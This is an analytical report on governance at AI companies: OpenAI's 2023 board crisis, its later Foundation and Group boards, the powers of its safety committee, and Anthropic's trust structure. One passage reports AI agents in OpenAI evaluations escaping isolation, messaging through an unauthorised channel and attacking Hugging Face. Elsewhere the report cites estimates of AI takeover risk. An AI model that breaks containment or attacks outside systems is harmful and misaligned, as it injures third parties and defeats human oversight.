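At the same time, the four directors were considering a far more drastic change than replacing the chief executive. Over the weekend they spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic, a competitor, would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner testified that it was worth considering "among our set of difficult options", as Field and Lopatto (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The talks ended quickly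 because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

On Sunday the board said in a statement that it stood by its decision. Meanwhile, D'Angelo was looking for a compromise. In text messages that evening and overnight, Altman told Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had rejected D'Angelo's proposal. Murati told Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and that it would not be her. The directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

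On Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees sent the board a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, where Nadella had offered to hire the whole company. Murati signed first. That day, 701 of 778 employees (90%) had signed, according to a post reproduced by Search Engine Journal. Field gives the final number as more than 750, which would be about 96% of the same workforce.

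Sutskever was one of the signatories. He later said he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". He owned vested shares worth about $4 billion at the time, but testified that he was not worried about losing them.

Other employees had money at stake too. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were reportedly preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. For many employees it was the first good chance in some time to turn shares into cash. Altman's return would probably save the sale, and Microsoft was looking at a way to compensate employees if he did not return. Heath reports a message in which OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares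 included.

Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return.

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, as Altman told staff in a message published by OpenAI.

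Although Microsoft had no vote, it had also influenced the choice of directors. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible members for a board under a returning Altman. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined, according to Wired's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella described Microsoft's comments as suggestions.

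### The review and the trial

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI reported in a summary that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Those two findings are compatible, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it does not trust without proving that it had no alternative. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had moved too fast to make a full inquiry, given Altman no chance to respond, and told no key stakeholders in advance. The directors had expected the dismissal to reduce the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

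The summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. McCauley's testimony is compatible with this. Half of her six incidents involved safety reviews, but her complaint was about whether Altman had told the truth about the reviews rather than whether a particular model was dangerous. A board that relies on its chief executive for safety information has good reason to care about both.

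OpenAI did not release the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024), so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. The review committee consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had previously proposed him as a director. She also recalled that when D'Angelo interviewed Taylor for the earlier vacancy, Taylor mentioned that he had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever, who had less reason than most to defend the new board, knew of nothing that cast doubt on Taylor's or Summers's independence.

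Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose. On 18 May 2026, a jury found that he had sued too late. The jurors did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The nine advisory jurors were unanimous, and the judge accepted their verdict and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The trial produced sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal but no ruling on whether the directors were right to dismiss him.

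The witnesses also had personal interests. Altman was a defendant. Sutskever's OpenAI shares were by then worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), yet he repeated his accusations against Altman, who was still running the company. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and paid expert for Musk's side, testified that a nonprofit's board should not tolerate a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. He was responding to facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). His testimony therefore supports the board's right to act on such facts but is not evidence that they are true.

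### Would nine directors have decided differently?

Sutskever testified that he did not think removing Altman was feasible until directors left, which gives Mayer's argument some support. If he counted Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd as friendly to Altman, then they, Altman and Brockman made up five of the nine directors. The four who dismissed Altman in November could not have outvoted them.

But this argument depends on who would have filled the three empty seats on a board of nine. If OpenAI had chosen three of the safety experts it considered, they might well have sided with Toner and McCauley, and the four directors who removed Altman would have needed only one more vote. The motion would probably have failed if Altman's candidates, possibly including Taylor, had filled those seats instead.

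Three more directors with no loyalty to either side could easily have failed to stop the dismissal, even if they were sceptical of it. For illustration, if each had an independent 30% chance of supporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 66% (1 − 0.7³). At 10% each, it is 27%. A simple two-thirds rule would not have stopped the four directors either, because they already made up two-thirds of the board.

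A larger board might have prepared better, because it would have been more likely to include someone who had dismissed a chief executive before and knew to hear the other side, secure a successor and call the main investor. Sutskever thought the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced "in board matters", and at the trial he added that their legal advice "wasn't very good". Toner acknowledged that they had not consulted Altman's or Brockman's personnel files or asked for the views of investors or customers.

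Those were all problems of skill and method, and the board did not need nine members to solve them. One experienced director among the six could have insisted on interviews with the people named in Sutskever's memo. Without those interviews, extra directors would have added little, because nine people reading the same screenshots from Murati would have made most of the same mistakes.

A larger board would also have made secrecy harder. If each of three additional directors had a 20% chance of alerting Altman, the chance that at least one would have done so is about half (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). With warning, he might have answered the accusations, and the directors might have dropped the weaker ones. But he might instead have persuaded a director to change sides, as Sutskever feared, and a board with real grounds for dismissal would have lost its chance to act on them.

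The dismissal of Arthur Demoulas at the supermarket chain Market Basket makes board size look even less important. Three directors were enough to remove him. They also began in secret, but they waited about four months after suspending him to dismiss him, and the dismissal held. Shareholders with most of the votes could have replaced the directors but did not, an advantage OpenAI's board lacked. Market Basket's workers also had no outside company offering to hire all of them, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff.

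Board size probably had more effect on how easily the decision was reversed. Without Altman and Brockman, the board had four directors. Under the 2016 rules, three of them made a quorum and two votes could pass a motion. When Sutskever changed sides on Monday, that was a quarter of the board. Altman's supporters had only a few directors to pressure, and one of those was already looking for a compromise. On a board of nine, they would have needed to win over more people, and directors with experience of such fights might have held out longer.

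The vacancies may have mattered more than the number of seats. They gave Sutskever the majority he was waiting for, and the fight over filling them deepened the distrust. McCauley said the failure to add independent members and a safety expert had worsened the directors' concerns. A board with six fixed seats, all filled by an agreed procedure, would have had less reason to fear that the next appointment would decide who controlled the company.

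### Staff and investors who could leave

In June 2023, Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes that remark and a reply from the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded that the board could not fire him after all, "and that was bad". Altman later conceded something similar on a podcast that Musk's lawyers raised at the trial, saying that the board had the legal power to dismiss him but "in practice it didn't quite work".

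The directors had no legal obligation to give way. Even without Sutskever, the other three were a majority and could have kept Altman out, though doing so might have left them with very little to govern. Altman testified that the outgoing board itself rehired him and appointed its successors, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

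Microsoft's leverage came from its contracts and its money. It supplied the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on and could have threatened to withhold it. Microsoft and other investors could also have held back future funding, depending on the terms of their deals. Nadella's offer of jobs removed most of the risk from the employees' threat to resign, because they could leave and keep working together. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new competitor and to "hang onto the band" that had built the technology.

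Still, the directors had some influence over how staff and investors reacted, so the ability of staff and capital to leave does not fully explain why the vote failed. The directors never gave a public example of what Altman had done. Nadella said at the trial that he "never got clarity" about the reasons, and called the dismissal "amateur city". Shear, whom the directors themselves had chosen, also wanted evidence. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", so the board had no plan for persuading them.

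Murati might have made the biggest difference. She had supplied much of the material against Altman, and she ran research, product and safety. According to Toner, Murati told the directors she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could make the decision look legitimate, but she would not tell her team how much her complaints had contributed to it. Toner said Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati testified that her concerns about Altman had been entirely about management. The directors had accepted her evidence without making sure she would support their conclusion.

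The letter also overstates how many employees were loyal to Altman. According to an account on SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Others may have signed to protect the share sale, or because nearly all their colleagues had. If the board had explained itself on Friday, with Murati's public support, some of these people might have waited, though nobody knows whether enough of them would have.

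Better preparation could not have removed the financial incentives, though. Altman was popular, his return would protect the value of employees' shares, and Microsoft was ready and able to hire them all. Even if the directors had disclosed everything, several hundred employees might still have signed a letter calling for his return.

Sutskever recalled that when executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Her reply was reasonable in principle, because the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and not to preserve a company. But OpenAI's researchers would not have stopped work, since most of them had threatened to continue it at Microsoft under Altman, where the nonprofit's directors could not dismiss him. A board of nine would also have had to choose between reinstating Altman and risking the loss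 of most of the researchers to Microsoft.

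## OpenAI since 2024: a larger board under a foundation

OpenAI's board had three members when Sam Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023. OpenAI now has two boards, one with eleven directors for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one with nine for OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Dismissing the chief executive at a full meeting now probably takes six votes, up from the four that removed Altman in 2023. The Foundation is supposed to supervise the Group, but all nine Group directors also sit on the Foundation's board, so most of the Foundation's directors are supervising a board they belong to.

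### From three directors to eleven

Until October 2025, the nonprofit's board was the only one that mattered at OpenAI. The table counts voting directors.

| Date | Change | Foundation | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor and Larry Summers join Adam D'Angelo | 3 | – |
| March 2024 | Sam Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo join | 7 | – |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | 8 | – |
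| August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | 9 | – |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | 10 | – |
| During 2025 | Simo leaves | 9 | – |
| October 2025 | Everyone except Kolter also joins the new Group board | 9 | 8 |
| November 2025 | Summers leaves | 8 | 7 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join both boards | 10 | 9 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins the Foundation board only | 11 | 9 |

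The directors who joined in March 2024 mainly brought experience of running large organisations. According to NTD's *Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI's Board of Directors Amid Reshuffle*, Desmond-Hellmann had led the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, Seligman had been president of Sony Entertainment, and Simo ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. None of them was an AI researcher. Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, added knowledge of cybersecurity. Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how to protect AI models against attack. Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joined as OpenAI was preparing to spend heavily on data centres.

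Simo gave up her seat the year she became head of OpenAI's applications business, which left Altman as the only executive on the board. Summers, the board's only economist, resigned after the publication of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

The next two directors were Vélez, who founded the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the custody bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read their appointment as preparation for a stock market listing that could come in 2027. Vince may also be useful beyond the listing, since he was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, according to 康 (2026), in *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理*.

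Paul Christiano was one of the four safety experts the old board considered in 2023, when it could not agree on anyone. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on its board and its safety committee, but made him only a non-voting observer on the Group board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models.

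In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices.

The board therefore has the kind of expert it lacked in 2023. But the only two directors who have made their careers in AI research, Kolter and Christiano, are also the only two without a vote on the Group board.

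### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business and concentrated on charity. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because they oversee charities in the states where it is incorporated and headquartered, respectively. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity".

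The threat of a takeover by Elon Musk soon gave OpenAI another reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend him off. In May, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, with 20 commitments attached.

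The most important rules are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Foundation holds special Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the Group's directors and the power to remove them. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create most kinds of new shares that carry votes on directors. New investors therefore cannot simply buy control of the board.

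Existing shareholders have some power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics of the restructuring, examined the Group's certificate of incorporation in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Holders of two-thirds of the votes can dismiss a Group director, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three people on a board of nine.

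At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation owned about 26% of the Group, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. If each share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it to reach two-thirds (66.7 ÷ 74). The Foundation would then choose the replacement and could pick someone with the same views.

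The chair of the Safety and Security Committee, currently Kolter, must be a Foundation director and may not be a Group director. By late October 2026 the Foundation also needed another director without a seat on the Group board. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), from the Delaware Department of Justice, describes the condition as at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the Group board. Christiano's appointment meets that condition. California's wording is less clear. It calls for "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit). If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the existing directors had to give up a Group seat, and a newcomer would not count. It could also mean anyone on the board at the deadline.

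Most of the Group's directors must be independent, but the Group board itself decides whether someone has a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Only independent directors may serve on the Group's audit, pay and nominations committees.

On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not balance public purpose against shareholders' interests, as they usually would. A director who voted to release a risky model because a delay would cost too much revenue would be breaking this rule, but the violation would be hard to prove because the director could argue that earning revenue helps the mission.

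The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the Group, a change to its mission, a reduction of the Class N rights or a move out of California. Delaware's attorney general gets similar notice, except about a move. The attorneys general have no automatic veto, but three weeks is long enough to prepare a lawsuit. The notice requirement does not cover replacing directors or dismissing the chief executive, so a dismissal like the one in November 2023 could take both offices by surprise.

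The Foundation's directors could undo much of this structure themselves by giving up the Class N shares, because the Foundation controls the Group only while it holds them. The memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, and under ordinary voting rules six of the eleven directors could make it. They would still owe a legal duty to the mission and would almost certainly have to give the 21 days' notice first, so this reversal could not be as sudden as Altman's dismissal.

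### Who can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) describes the committee as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model.

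Altman was on the committee when the board created it in May 2024 but left that September, when Kolter became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reported that OpenAI had named four members by the time of the restructuring, so the committee has five with Christiano if nobody has left.

If all five members attend, three votes would halt a release. Under Delaware's default committee rules, three members make a quorum and two of them can pass a motion, so two votes might be enough. The actual rule could be different, because it would be in a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI has not published.

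The number of votes needed to stop a release also depends on the committee's procedure. The memorandum gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. A 2–2 tie among the four members would stop a release that needs majority approval, but would allow one that goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. The contract between the Foundation and the Group should settle which procedure applies, but it isn't public either.

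At a full meeting, Kolter and Christiano cannot halt a release without the support of one of the other three, all of whom also sit on the Group board. Those three are also bound by the rule that only the mission counts, whichever board they are acting for. But they will have heard the commercial case for the release as Group directors, and may already have approved plans that depend on it.

The committee's members also have no publicly known protection against removal. If the majority rule in the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws still applies, six Foundation directors could remove Christiano from the board. They could probably change the committee's membership without notifying regulators in advance, since the memorandum requires advance notice only of material changes to the committee's authority. Replacing Kolter would be slightly harder, because the new chair could not sit on the Group board.

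### Who could dismiss the chief executive

In 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman directly. Since October 2025, the Group board has held that power, and the Group's bylaws have made dismissal harder. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), it now takes two-thirds of the non-employee directors. The rule became public through papers that David Schizer, the Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, prepared for the trial. OpenAI has not published the full bylaws.

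The Group has eight directors who are not employees, so dismissal requires six votes and three directors can block it. Before Vélez and Vince joined, it had six such directors, and dismissal required only four votes, but it still took three to block it.

Schizer, by contrast, calculated in May 2026 that Altman needed only two allies among the directors to keep his job. But if two of the six outside directors had supported him, the other four would have been exactly two-thirds. Schizer's figure would be right if the rule counted Altman's own vote or required more than two-thirds. On today's board of nine, dismissal takes six votes under any of these readings.

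The rule might count only directors who attend, in which case four votes would be enough at a meeting of five outside directors. Resignations would also lower the number of votes needed, from six back to four if two of the eight outside directors left. A series of departures could therefore make it easier to remove the chief executive, as it did in 2023.

A majority of the Foundation's board can get around the supermajority. Suppose that four of the Group's eight outside directors want to dismiss the chief executive and four do not. The motion falls two votes short. But if Kolter and Christiano also favour dismissal, the six of them are a majority of the Foundation's eleven directors. They could replace two of the opponents on the Group board with people who favour dismissal, which would give the motion the six votes it needs.

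This assumes that the Foundation removes Group directors by an ordinary majority. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement says that removal takes only a board vote, but doesn't specify the majority required. If the 2016 rules on quorums and meetings also still apply, six Foundation directors make a quorum and four can pass a motion. In the worst case, then, four people could start the process, as in 2023. They would need most of their colleagues to be absent, though, and would have to recruit new Group directors quickly or in secret.

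The supermajority requirement does less to prevent a dismissal from being reversed. Suppose six directors dismiss Altman over the objections of two, and he keeps his own seat. If hiring a chief executive takes an ordinary majority, he and the two dissenters would need to persuade only two of the six to have five of the nine votes. Staff and investors who wanted him back could focus their pressure on those six.

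### A sturdier board, or a friendlier one

The best evidence that the larger board is sturdier is that it lost two directors in 2025, Simo and Summers, with no sign that a faction used the vacancies to take control, unlike in 2023. Their departures shrank the board from ten to eight. The new directors also have much more experience of corporate conflict. Taylor, for example, chaired Twitter's board while Musk tried to buy the company and then tried to back out.

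The calm could also mean that few of the directors would want to challenge Altman. Of the four people who voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo remains on the board, and every other outside director joined in the deal that brought Altman back or later. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) said a future nonprofit board could in theory fire the leadership again, but called this extremely unlikely because the board was "now much more tightly under his control". Transformer similarly described the directors as largely deferring to Altman.

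Neither article gave much evidence, and a board can support its chief executive because it thinks he is doing well. But when a board never removes anyone, outsiders can't tell whether its directors are satisfied with the chief executive or under his control. Nobody has tested OpenAI's ability to remove its leader since 2023.

The overlap between the boards is a more concrete problem. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group board, so the Foundation could not remove Group directors for neglecting the mission unless some of them voted to remove themselves or their colleagues. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the Foundation's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" if directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the business. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a charity in a coalition that opposed the deal, told CalMatters, "There's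 a bazillion conflicts of interest here." At Anthropic, by contrast, a separate trust will appoint most of the directors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

The one real advantage of overlap is that it keeps the Foundation's directors informed. A Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders would depend on the Group's management for information, and the old board learned of ChatGPT's release from social media. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem with observers such as Kolter, who can attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees and receives everything its directors regularly receive. If two observers can stay well informed this way, several more Foundation directors probably could too, which weakens the case for having nine people on both boards.

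Business ties add to doubts about independence. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. By the coalition's count, a majority of the directors have some tie to OpenAI's business or a stake in the AI sector. Being a customer is a fairly weak conflict of interest, because a bank can change suppliers, but it gives a director a reason to want new models soon and at a good price.

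The Foundation itself has a larger financial interest. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. Keeping Kolter and Christiano off the Group board does not remove that incentive, because they still have it, at least on the Foundation's behalf.

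### Whether OpenAI uses its safeguards

The September 2026 assessment rated OpenAI compliant on five of the 20 commitments and presumed it compliant on another eight, for which there was no public sign of a breach but often little evidence either way. It found three potential breaches and one case of partial compliance. The other three commitments were uncertain or not yet due. One of those was the requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment has since addressed that requirement, subject to the question about California's wording.

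The committee has used its power over releases, though many critics expected it to be a rubber stamp. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had formally requested delays twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He reported no pushback from the company. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were affected, how long the delays lasted or what changed as a result. Management may have accepted the delays because it respects the committee, or because they caused little disruption.

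A harder test came in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was working on unreleased models. AI agents in its cybersecurity evaluations escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, about a week after it took place.

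Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about the earlier warning signs. A veto over releases would not have helped, because the harm came from testing. The committee's mandate also covers model development, so it could have asked for better isolation or monitoring, but only if someone had told it about the problem or it had its own staff looking for problems.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has any such staff. Its members are part-time directors, and the Foundation's known hires work mainly on grants and general operations. If the committee does lack staff, the Foundation's board can fix that. Under the memorandum, the Group must supply the personnel and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision in any dispute about what is reasonable. But at the trial, Taylor,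 who chairs both boards, called the Group the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

The committee may also lack an up-to-date standard to apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. It does not mention the committee's power to stop a release, and it leaves the safeguards for models with critical capabilities to be decided later. By September 2026, OpenAI had designated a model, Astra, as having critical capabilities in hacking.

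OpenAI does not appear to have answered the assessment directly. In August it had promised to update the framework, said it was slowing model training in the meantime, and put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. According to Сизов, TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents and got no reply. The Foundation's announcement about Christiano comes closest to a response. In it, the Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and argued that governance is stronger with people who will challenge prevailing assumptions.

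In November 2026 Christiano publicly put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, and said of some of the AI labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Two weeks later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". If Christiano wanted the committee to stop such research at OpenAI, he would need at least one other member to agree, or two at a full meeting. The committee's authority would also have to cover research that is still far from release, which depends on the resolution and the contract that OpenAI has kept private.

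## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors and a share held by the founders

Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, lets a group of trustees who own none of its shares choose most of its directors. Its seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes on nearly everything else that shareholders decide. When all seven board seats are filled, the four directors the trust chose can dismiss the chief executive even if every founder objects. In autumn 2026, however, one of those four seats was empty, which left the trust without a majority.

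The founders gained their voting power with Anthropic's initial public offering, which closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The trust was created about three years earlier.

### How the trust works

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. As a public benefit corporation, the company could already weigh profit against its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But its shareholders could replace directors who gave up too much profit. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors with suitable incentives for decisions whose consequences would reach far beyond the company.

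Its solution was Class T, a class of stock that only the trust can hold. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Class T lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors over time. That number is now four of seven, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The trust can generally remove those directors too, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Class T carries no share of the profits and no vote on other shareholder matters.

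The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names the chair as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on defence and foreign policy; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July; and Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive.

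Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Investors can't vote them out, and nobody else can unless the trust's private rules allow it. Because the terms are short, a majority of trustees can also quietly change the trust's direction by declining to renew a colleague's term.

Like Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's nonprofit board chose its own members, and in 2023 it couldn't agree on anyone to fill its vacancies. A trust with four members could also split 2–2 over whom to choose as the fifth.

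If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of them must agree to choose most of Anthropic's directors, whether four or five are in office. Just before Stubbs joined, the trust had only three members, so two people could have chosen most of the board. Vacancies on the trust can lower the number of people needed to change the company's course, as they did on OpenAI's board.

Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They advise executives on major decisions. Under the rules in force before the offering, they were also entitled to advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

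Bilanz goes further, reporting that the trust can stop company decisions. The trust's influence over the board probably explains this. Trustees who object to a planned transfer can ask their directors to vote against it and replace those who refuse. This takes longer than a veto and requires the trustees to learn of the decision in time, but the duty to notify them covers only certain actions.

### A check by employees

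Three trustees, who answer to nobody, could in principle replace four directors with people who would dismiss the chief executive. Delaware's default rule for shareholders would let them do this in writing, without a meeting or notice. Such an abrupt reversal would take only the three trustees and their four appointees, none of whom would need to have worked at Anthropic or to own any of it.

To guard against a bad choice by the trust, Anthropic allows the board's nominating committee to refer some of the trust's choices to a vote of employees. Employees other than the co-founders receive their own class of stock, Class E, which has no economic value and carries votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

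Companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange usually need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board, on the committee. She is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the trust proposed directors who seemed likely to dismiss him, she would help to decide whether employees could vote on them.

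She might not be able to do this alone. A committee normally acts by majority, and the full board can normally change who sits on its committees. The trust's directors outnumber the others on the full board, so its existing directors could protect its new ones unless Anthropic's rules fix the committee's membership.

If Anthropic's employees backed Dario Amodei against the trust, as OpenAI's backed Sam Altman in their 2023 letter, the trust would probably lose. Anthropic's employees might also worry about the value of their shares.

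But in a secret ballot, unlike an open letter, Anthropic's employees could support the trust without anyone knowing. A ballot would also give them time to hear both sides, which OpenAI's employees never had.

The check is much weaker against directors already in office. If four trust-elected directors decide to dismiss the chief executive, a vote on the trust's choice of directors comes too late to stop them. Employees could still threaten to leave, and the trust would have to expect that.

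### An empty seat in autumn 2026

In May 2026 Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, resigned from one of the trust's four seats on the board. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, suspected a conflict of interest. By 7 October, more than four months later, the trust had not replaced him. It was also short of trustees for part of that time, which may have slowed the search.

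| Who chose the director, before the offering | Directors on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred shareholders | Yasmin Razavi |

Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell was an official in the first Trump White House, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, so loops worked it out by elimination.

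The trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one seat was vacant and the trust had elected only three of the six directors in office. At the time, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The vacancy therefore shifted control of a divided board from the trust's directors to the chief executive's side. For example, if the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a new model and the other three had not, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have broken the tie and released it. A fourth trust-elected director who shared their view would have given the trust's directors a 4–3 majority.

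In a vote on his own dismissal, he would have had an obvious conflict of interest and no deciding vote, but a 3–3 tie would have defeated the motion anyway. Under Delaware's default rules, the trust's three directors could have dismissed him only if one of the other three sided with them or missed the meeting. The trust's directors could not have met alone, because the quorum on a seven-seat board is four.

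Directors do not always side with whoever elected them. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan might trust Dario Amodei's judgment on most questions, and Razavi was not one of the founders. The example shows what the rules allowed in a serious disagreement, when voting rules matter most.

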